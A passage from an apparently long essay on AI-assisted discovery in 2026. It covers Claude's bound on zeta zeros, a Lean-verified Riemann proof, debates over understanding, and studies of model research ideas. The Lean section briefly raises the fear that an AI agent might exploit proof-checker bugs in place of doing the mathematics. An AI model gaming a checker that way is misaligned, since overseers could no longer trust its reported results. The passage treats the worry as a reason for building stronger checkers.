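where $\rho$ runs over the zeros. Each zero adds a wave to the total, and if its real part is $\beta$, the height of the wave grows like $x^{\beta}$. If every $\beta$ is 1/2, every wave grows like $\sqrt{x}$. A single zero at $\beta=7/8$ would add a wave that grows like $x^{7/8}$, which is a million times as large as $\sqrt{x}$ when $x$ is $10^{16}$.

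### Two thirds of the zeros

Some mathematicians tried to prove that at least a certain share of the zeros are on the line, since nobody can check infinitely many of them one by one. Over several decades they raised the proven share to 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude then raised it to 67.2%.

Claude did this by combining two bodies of work. One began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how zeros are distributed along the line. These techniques required assuming the Riemann hypothesis, so using them to prove that zeros are on the line would have been circular. More recently, Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh showed how to remove the assumption.

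The second ingredient was a paper from 2000 by Enrico Bombieri about a quadratic form that André Weil had introduced. A quadratic form assigns a number to each point or function. For example, $x^2-y^2$ is positive along the $x$ direction and negative along the $y$ direction. In Claude's construction, zeros on the line produce positive directions and zeros off the line produce negative ones, so proving that there are many positive directions can show that many zeros are on the line.

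A simple inequality shows how to count positive directions without finding any of them. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the strengths of the form in $n$ independent directions. If they add up to more than zero, the number $p$ of positive ones satisfies

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{(\lambda_1+\cdots+\lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\cdots+\lambda_n^2}$$

If the strengths are 3, 2, 1 and −1, their sum is 5 and the sum of their squares is 15. So $p$ is at least 25/15, and therefore at least two. Its true value is three. Claude used an inequality of this general kind. The inequality needs only two totals, and Claude could work out the second from information about the primes.

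In the step that Anthropic describes as courageous, Claude treated the whole space at once, with the positive and negative directions together, and allowed cross-terms, like the $xy$ in $x^2+xy-y^2$, instead of first simplifying the form to remove them. The calculation that followed was of a familiar kind, so the new step was the choice of how to set up the problem. Everything else was already in print, but the experts who had written it had not put it together in this way. This is very close to what Patel had asked for in 2023, though he asked about symptoms rather than theorems.

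Claude also chose the problem, in a sense. Jarred Sumner, the employee who started the work, had asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the new bound was a by-product. Claude first generated and tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Sumner asked it to try again, then mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped because the model at first treated progress on such a famous problem as unlikely.

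The second attempt took a day and a half and involved about 60 subagents, separate instances of Claude that each work on part of a task. Two of them developed the key ideas, and 13 others contributed ideas to those two. Another 30 tried to produce something new and failed. Thirteen checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, proved the result again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. Claude produced 31 million tokens in all.

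That is an enormous amount of text, but a fairly small search. Picking 650 random pairs from ten thousand papers would cover only about one in 77,000 of the possible pairs. Something in the model must have steered it towards combinations that had a chance of working. But the 650 excludes any ideas Claude considered and dropped within its reasoning. Companies also publicise successes more readily than failures, so outsiders can't tell how often an effort like this succeeds.

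Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the proof, and Claude worked with another staff member on a version that a computer could check. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper. Goldston is one of the four mathematicians whose work Claude had used. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, then confirmed the result by a more intuitive route and went further. He compares Claude's approach to using big machines to pull a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully because they also want to know how the treasure got there.

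### A chain of theta lifts

About three months later, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis raised the figure from 67.2% to 100%. In October, AI had proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, a result that Aaronson thought already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on the website Metaculus still did not expect a proof of the hypothesis until about 2035. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November, having found it with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a family of related functions.

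Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three steps. The first and hardest sets an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. Over arbitrarily late stretches of numbers, from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, these sums never exceed $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. (If $Y$ is 10,000, the stretch ends at a million.) A zero to the right of the line would eventually make such a sum exceed the limit, so the second step concludes that there are no such zeros. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so the third step rules out any to the left.

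Alpöge says the argument descends from one by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler, related problem. For example, the equation $y^2=x^3+x+1$ has about 101 solutions in arithmetic modulo 101, and Weil proved in the 1940s that the exact number differs from 101 by at most $2\sqrt{101}$, or about 20. This bound is the Riemann hypothesis for that kind of arithmetic, with the same square root.

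In 1969, Stepanov found a much more elementary proof for equations like this one. In outline, he built a polynomial that is zero at every solution with a high *multiplicity*, in the way that $(x-3)^2$ is zero at 3 with multiplicity 2. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros if each counts as often as its multiplicity. If every solution has multiplicity $M$, the number of solutions $N$ therefore satisfies

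$$N\le\frac{D}{M}$$

If a polynomial of degree 1,200 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution, there can be at most 120 solutions. A zero has multiplicity at least 2 when the polynomial's derivative is also zero at that point. The method is hard to transfer to whole numbers because they can't be differentiated the way polynomials can.

Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, shows roughly who supplied which idea. Its timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results. One of them ruled out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of the related functions that would lie very far from the line. Alpöge recognised the argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. Meanwhile, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) proposed a project in which people would use AI to explore arguments against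 Siegel zeros and understand them better.

Alpöge came up with the overall plan. In a toy version of the problem, he was combining two different ideas, one of which gave a surprisingly simple proof of a famous theorem related to Riemann's. He then guided the work to the corresponding case for whole numbers, where he and Claude looked to theta lifts for a substitute for multiplicity. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function, called an automorphic form, into another with different symmetries. Each lift has the effect of a small increase in multiplicity, so a long chain of lifts can replace a high multiplicity.

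Claude proposed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a von Mangoldt sum up to $X$, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians, though he added "what else could it be?" He says there were tens of such moments, and that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. He also says he has little mastery of the automorphic forms that this part of the proof relies on.

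On this account, Claude filled the most important gap in someone else's plan. This took more than routine calculation, because a specialist who had hoped to work on this problem since he was a student had not supplied the answer. However, the account is one person's recollection, written within days by an employee of the company that sells Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. The account mentions confusion and all-nighters but not how many attempts failed, so the amount of search is much harder to judge than for the zeta bound.

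### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published the proof only as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the code is about 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such code, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? The third question matters because a small change to a definition, such as what counts as a zero, could make a theorem trivial without changing its name.

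Volunteers answered all four within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

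Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had just created one of them, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen any agent try this unless asked to.

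The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, but on the day the proof was released, nobody could have explained it in full. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how well people had digested them, and put this one last. A first look suggested that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry.

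### Counterexamples and single prompts

In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, says that if a polynomial function multiplies areas, or volumes in higher dimensions, by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another polynomial function reverses it. For example, the function that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x,\,y+x^2)$ bends shapes but leaves their areas unchanged, and the function that sends $(u,v)$ to $(u,\,v-u^2)$ reverses it. A counterexample also multiplies areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, but it sends two different points to the same place, so no function can reverse it.

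The counterexample is easy to check, and mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). But a lucky search could produce the same formula as a deep idea, so the formula alone doesn't show how the model found it. The result is strong evidence that a model can find what experts had missed for almost 90 years, but weak evidence about how well the model understands algebraic geometry.

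Mathematicians already knew the general strategy for the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow allow a smooth flow to break down in a finite time. OpenAI released a solution in September. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, followed with a stronger one, also relying heavily on AI. Tao says their proof takes one of the expected approaches. They used a computer to construct an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. In Boden's terms this is exploring, since others had already outlined the approach but nobody had managed to complete it.

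Many results needed much less human involvement. OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, and most came from a single prompt, according to the Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. Earlier in the year, the writer Ananyo Bhattacharya reported that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, had used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. Experts thought the method was new. If they are right, the idea probably came from the model, because Price did not have the background to supply it.

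### Is this only recombination at scale?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls the proof truly amazing but compares it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by brute force in 1997. As far as he has heard, the proof introduces no new techniques or concepts. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) prefers to compare it to Move 37, a move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016 and that expert Go players found both strange and brilliant.

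Neither game is a close match. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and always had a complete list of legal moves. Number theory has no such list of ideas, and Claude found the zeta bound after hundreds of failed ideas, not billions. The comparison with brute force better fits the length of the Riemann proof. Alpöge has said that most of the code is probably unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

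The zeta bound was clearly recombination, and Anthropic presents it that way. But theorems are much harder to recombine than the language skills in Skill-Mix, because the conclusions of one have to match the assumptions of another, and most combinations fail. Goedecke's point about people also applies here, since rejecting Claude's result as a discovery because it is recombination would mean rejecting most published mathematics too.

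The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method already existed, but a chain whose length grows with the size of the sum seems to be more than a new pairing of old results. The proof is also some evidence of deep knowledge as defined earlier, because Claude had to apply a principle from polynomials to a setting where its usual form makes no sense. But this is only one example, and Alpöge had already pointed out the analogy.

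The consistency of the finished proof is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Wentworth took contradictions in models' proofs as a sign that the models had no single picture of the argument. The millions of lines of Lean contain no such contradictions, but a model with a fragmented picture could still produce a consistent proof if a checker sent back each mistake for another try. The result therefore shows what Claude can achieve with Lean and an expert, but it shows much less about how Claude's weights represent number theory.

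### How much of the work did people do?

Marcus also argues that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge was well prepared. He had written a doctoral thesis in number theory at Princeton, and he recognised within days what OpenAI's argument about Siegel zeros might lead to. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, but the breakthrough also drew on months of earlier work with Claude.

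The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026). Outsiders had neither Alpöge's experience nor Anthropic's unreleased models, so the two are hard to separate. One test would be to give the same model everything that was public on 6 October and ask it for a proof without expert help. If it succeeded, Marcus would be wrong about what the model needed.

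The objection doesn't apply to the zeta bound, where the person involved was not a mathematician and offered little except encouragement. It also doesn't apply to most of OpenAI's October results. Models can therefore reach new mathematics without expert guidance, though an expert chose the target and planned the approach for the hardest result so far. People may have been essential to that proof, but that doesn't make Claude's part routine, since mathematicians would expect a human colleague who suggested the $\sqrt{X}$ chain to be named as an author.

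### Is a proof that nobody understands an empty triumph?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede accept that AI has answered important questions, including a conjecture of Erdős's that had been open for 80 years, but in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* they argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. Historically, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and others could check those ideas for themselves. On this view, a 17-million-line proof that no person can follow doesn't serve its purpose.

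Some mathematicians feel the same. After the release, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was outrageous of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand.

Persiflage disagrees with Conrad and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He argues that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but now one can exist without that understanding. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf for others to read. After a reader objected, he agreed that the comparison wrongly suggests Alpöge played no active part.

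A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted a 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove the same hypothesis. Masullo said it was far from ready. Conrad had been reading it for months. According to McBurnett, about 90 people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 false statements. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. People could share and discuss the draft, as De Toffoli and Duede would want, but it did not establish the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs contain gaps and mistakes, but argue that certainty alone is not enough.

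People can also come to understand a proof after it has been found. By the end of November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, making it 58 times shorter. Others had produced readable accounts of 73 and 265 pages. The company Axiom had extended the method to many more functions, although that work depends on three published theorems that it does not prove in Lean. Since other people could shorten the proof and build on it within ten days, it is difficult to call it empty.

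The earlier results followed the same course. Lamzouri found a more intuitive way to reach the zeta bound and learned something new from it. Experts also worked through October's proof that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about what mathematicians should value. Proofs of open problems used to be a good sign of understanding, because people could rarely produce them without it. Now that they can, the educator Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which help readers see why someone would think of an argument. Tao similarly distinguishes a theorem's first proof from its right proof, and thinks finding the right one is the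 most valuable part of the process.

A proof that nobody has read can still contain an insight. Alpöge explained the idea of the $\sqrt{X}$ chain in a few sentences, and other mathematicians could think about it before working through any of the code. It will take longer to find out how many more such ideas the proof contains. The longest readable account, Rubinstein's 265 pages, still takes 13 statements as given. Until experts can explain those too, they can be sure that the theorem is true but can't judge how original its proof is.

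## How good are models' ideas when no automatic check exists?

Volunteers confirmed the Riemann proof in only a day because Lean could check every step. Most research has nothing like Lean. A proposal for a new drug or a better way to train a model remains a guess until somebody spends weeks or months trying it. Until then, the only quick test is to ask experts, whose opinions have turned out to be a poor guide to what works.

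### Proposals on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) made the first large comparison of research proposals by experts and a language model. They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics, which included reducing bias and improving factual accuracy. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that the wording would not reveal who had written it. The proposals received 298 reviews from 79 experts.

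On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers rated the novelty of the model's ideas 5.64 on average and that of the researchers' ideas 4.84. This difference was statistically significant in all three of the team's tests. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 to 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance. The overall scores were almost the same.

The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both put the idea near the top or near the bottom. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In similar tests on finished papers at two conferences, agreement was 66% and 72%.

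Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). The study therefore shows that a model from 2024 could write proposals that experts found novel, but not whether the ideas would work.

### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned proposal, 19 of them written by people and 24 by the model. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing whether a person or the model had come up with the idea.

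| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas before they were carried out and lower afterward, on every measure. With only 43 ideas, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the scores of the model's ideas is very unlikely to be. The safest conclusion is that carrying out the ideas eliminated the model's lead.

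The ranking changed mainly because the reviewers now had results. Before, many had scored a proposal assuming its method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". The experiments often showed no such improvements. For example, one of the model's proposals, an elaborate method for making chatbots more empathetic, did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. When reading the finished papers, reviewers also noticed heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with earlier methods, which they had rarely considered before.

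Overambitious plans explain a small part of the fall. Six of the model's proposals called for human evaluation, for example by native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out these six proposals did not change the conclusions.

The people who wrote the human proposals hadn't run the experiments either, yet their ideas mostly kept their scores. They may have benefited from unpublished experience. Someone who has spent years trying prompts knows many that failed, while a model learns mostly from papers about methods that succeeded. The study did not test this explanation. It found that scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related in most cases, so the expert reviewers were also bad at predicting which ideas would work.

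### Do the models of 2026 do better?

Both studies used a model from 2024 and covered only research on prompting. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with recent models. It gave six models a collection of papers that ended in 2025 and had them write proposals in four areas of computer science. Eleven reviewers then assessed 96 of the models' proposals and 96 papers that people had published in 2026, without being told which were which.

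The models' proposals averaged 58 out of 100 for presentation, close to the papers' 63, but 50 for expected success, compared with the papers' 71. The best-rated model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on expected success. As in the 2025 result, the proposals read well but may not work.

However, the comparison favours people. Researchers tend to publish ideas that have already worked, whereas nobody carried out the proposals. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, compared with 39% of the 2026 papers, so any dislike of AI writing could have lowered the proposals' scores. The six models did not include the strongest of 2026.

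Zhong and colleagues also compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers went on to publish. A model's proposals often addressed the same problem as a human paper but took a different approach. For example, some language models consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which work at any moment, and loading new parts takes time. In the human paper, researchers retrained the component that chooses the parts to favour those it had recently used. One proposal instead left the model unchanged and added software to predict which parts it would need next.

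That proposal differs from the paper but isn't obviously worse. The study's own results show that similarity to human research is a weak measure of quality, since Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched human papers most often but got the lowest ratings from reviewers. Still, proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest on expected success, 26 points below the papers, compared with 15 points below for proposals with a counterpart. If the models had been finding good ideas that people had overlooked, reviewers should have rated some of these proposals more highly.

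Other studies also found that models are better at choosing a problem than at working out how to address it. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), automated researchers were given the background to human papers and tried to reach the same decisions. Their best idea for each paper satisfied 42% of the checklist items about the problem, but only 12% of those about the method. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found a gap between AI and human papers of 2.2 standard deviations in the quality of ideas and 0.9 in execution.

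Agents that run their own experiments have a related weakness. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two cases in which agents used hundreds of hours of computing time and made minor findings that interested the original papers' authors. The agents did not substantively answer the main questions, partly because they settled on unpromising approaches too early. The study's researchers had asked them to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, but a second agent could decide that they had explored enough.

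### One good idea or many different ones

The studies so far mostly judge one proposal at a time. A model can do well on such a test and still be a poor source of ideas if it keeps offering the same ones. Of the 4,000 ideas that Claude generated for each topic in 2024, only about 200 were distinct. We can estimate the effect of this repetition with the pass@k formula, counting each distinct idea as one try. If each idea had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a breakthrough, 4,000 distinct ideas would have a 98% chance of including one, while 200 would have only an 18% chance, even though the average quality of the ideas would be the same.

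Asking several models instead of one may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these lists to score how similar the answers were, with 1 as the highest possible score. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

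Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better comparison. The original study compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the first comparison suggested.

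Neither team measured how varied people's answers are. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and many might well do so if given the same task. In the newer study, 80% of answers from 15 recent models compared time to a river, and the rest included many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. The models can therefore produce unusual comparisons, and a different prompt might elicit more of them.

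*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 design tasks, 25 ways of wording the request and five models. Some wordings followed formal creativity methods from engineering and management. Others just asked for wild or unconventional ideas, or had the model sort its first ideas into categories and then think of something outside them. These simple instructions generally raised novelty more than the formal methods did. But different models still gave similar answers, with a strong bias toward digital technology. The researchers measured novelty automatically, as distance from the ideas that ordinary requests produced, so a high score does not mean that an idea is useful.

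Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording their requests. With the strongest versions, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The number of different ideas rose only slightly, and that increase could be due to chance.

Models' research proposals are repetitive. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers, identified four to eight earlier works behind each, and asked nine models for a new idea based on the same works. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. People more often set out to explain something puzzling, expose a failure or build a way of measuring something. Patel had complained in 2023 that models made no new connections, but by 2026 they were often proposing connections.

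The task encouraged this, because the models were instructed to look for gaps across a handful of papers and the human authors were not. Even so, a model can propose a connection with very little effort. The zeta bound was valuable because the two bodies of work actually fit together and Claude could show it.

Repetition alone is not evidence of shallow knowledge, because a person who understands a problem perfectly might recommend the same best solution every time. Repetition is mainly a problem for science as a whole. If a thousand laboratories ask similar models what to study next, each may get a reasonable suggestion, but together they will explore much less than a thousand independent researchers would. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared agents' ideas with human papers across broad fields of science and concluded that the agents did not substantially expand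 the range of ideas.

### Hypotheses in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment can show whether a model's hypothesis is right, but not whether it was new. Novelty can be hard to judge, as with the Google system whose hypothesis matched an unpublished result in biology. A sceptic reported that the biologists had given the system a related finding that was already in print. If so, the system still drew a correct conclusion, but it started much closer to that conclusion than the first accounts suggested.

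The experiment also came before the hypothesis in this case, and the biologists already knew which question had an interesting answer. It is harder to propose an untested idea that later succeeds. Other systems did this in 2025, suggesting new uses for existing drugs and new treatment targets, which scientists then tested in the laboratory. Si and colleagues point out that these studies tested only one or two ideas each, too few to show how often such systems are right. One success in two hypotheses would be impressive, but one in 500 might be no better than screening drugs at random.

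A 2026 result in theoretical physics has a clearer claim to novelty. Physicists had long assumed that, at the simplest level of calculation, a certain class of interactions between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, comes to zero. OpenAI and physicists at four institutions showed that it does not in one special case. According to Anthropic's roundup *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), which calls the result genuinely new, GPT-5.2 conjectured the formula and an internal OpenAI model proved it. Because a proof settled the question, this case is closer to the mathematics of 2026 than to biology, where testing the conjecture would have required an experiment.

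### Where discoveries have sped up

Single cases can't show whether AI has sped up discovery overall. In its August 2026 survey, METR plotted the combined number of discoveries by people and machines over time and looked for a change in the rate around January 2026.

The clearest change was in software security. Besides OpenSSL, METR followed several widely used programs:

| Reported security flaws | All of 2025 | 2026, up to | Credited to AI in 2026 |
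|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36, 24 June | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342, 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, 11 August | 26 |

For cURL, this is about eight times the previous year's pace. At Microsoft, however, the reports credited AI with just over 1% of the flaws, and nobody knows how many others AI helped to find. It is also hard to tell from the rise how important the flaws are. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws grew by 45% over the previous half-year, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%. This gap may narrow, because attackers often take months to exploit a flaw.

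METR found that progress in mathematics has probably sped up, but the speedup is hard to measure. Monthly submissions of new papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. Lists of open problems are a better guide. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of about 100, and people solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025. By mid-August 2026 they had solved two more and half of another, and AI contributed to one of the full solutions and to the partial one. Even at the old rate, there would be about an 11% chance of three or more results in seven and a half months, so METR is right to call such evidence weak.

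METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which means making a program faster or better by some fixed measure. AI had set a new record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, and had made five contributions to a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, but the record times for these two tasks did not fall much faster than before. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and its developers credited a language model with only one change, which made it 0.6% faster. Some of the other measures could hardly have shown an acceleration. For example, the makers of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, measure its speed once a year, and their latest figure was from 2025.

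Besides spending, difficulty and secrecy, METR offers another possible explanation for the differences: some of the public data may be too poor to show a change.

The survey is already out of date for mathematics. METR listed six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as open, and by the end of November AI had helped to solve two of them. OpenAI's release of 377 results also came after the survey. These discoveries make it much harder to doubt that progress in mathematics has accelerated, so the contrast with optimisation is now wider, unless the optimisation records have also changed since August.

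### Shallow knowledge, or too little feedback?

If models lack only feedback, giving them feedback should improve their ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Their system turns a model's ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns the results. The model then combines its successful ideas or tries new ones, for up to ten rounds.

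One task was to improve how a small model learns mathematics. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy, the system's best idea reached 69.4%, and the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. The other task was to train a small language model faster. The system cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

In the most informative comparison, GPT-5 found better ideas when it received the results of earlier ones than when it generated the same number without feedback. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so feedback alone made the difference. In fields where an experiment takes months, a model has to work without this feedback.

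Even with feedback, two of the three models soon stopped improving. When the researchers used the experimental results as rewards to train another model, its average idea got better but its best idea did not, because it converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. The human record of 2.1 minutes also helps explain METR's puzzle about optimisation. Halving the time of a basic program is a real improvement, but it does not beat a public record that experts have already pushed much lower. A computer can score every attempt in such contests, so missing feedback can't be the main reason for the lack of progress there.

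Spending and secrecy probably matter more in optimisation. In April 2026, Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws, and nobody has announced anything similar for Stockfish. AI companies also have good reasons to hide better training methods from competitors. METR cites a few gains that companies did announce, such as a 15% improvement in how efficiently OpenAI's models generate text, but none of these appears in the public records METR followed. Outsiders can't tell how many more gains there are, so slow public progress in AI training methods is weak evidence about what models can do.

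Neither spending nor secrecy explains why research proposals that impressed reviewers turned out to be ineffective, but shallow knowledge could. A model that had learned what promising proposals look like, but not why methods succeed, would write good plans for sensible problems and choose the wrong approach. However, a model that did understand why methods succeed could make the same mistakes if nobody had written down the results it needed. People's ideas also resemble one another much more often in the problem than in the approach, because an approach is more specific, so part of this pattern would appear however well a model understood the subject.

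Feedback may also deepen a model's understanding. A program that checks answers lets a model practise on more varied problems, and variety helped small transformers form general mechanisms. A model may therefore understand mathematics more deeply than drug design partly because mathematics has better checkers. If so, a model that is given the ability to run experiments will improve at once but still lack the understanding that comes from years of practice.

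Ideas are also hard to judge before they are tested. In the 2024 study, the best AI judge agreed with the experts' ranking 53% of the time, barely above chance, and *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that AI judges of novelty were still brittle. Gwern's proposed search through pairs of concepts depends on a reliable critic, but neither AI nor expert reviewers have so far been reliable enough outside mathematics and software.

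A repeat of the 2025 study could help separate these explanations. Researchers would carry out two sets of proposals from one of the strongest current models, which could run small pilot experiments before writing the second set but not the first. If the pilots removed most of the drop in scores, the main problem would be a lack of feedback. If the model's ideas still failed much more often than people's did, the problem would more likely be what the model knows and how it uses that knowledge.

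## Can a model invent a new concept or overturn a framework?

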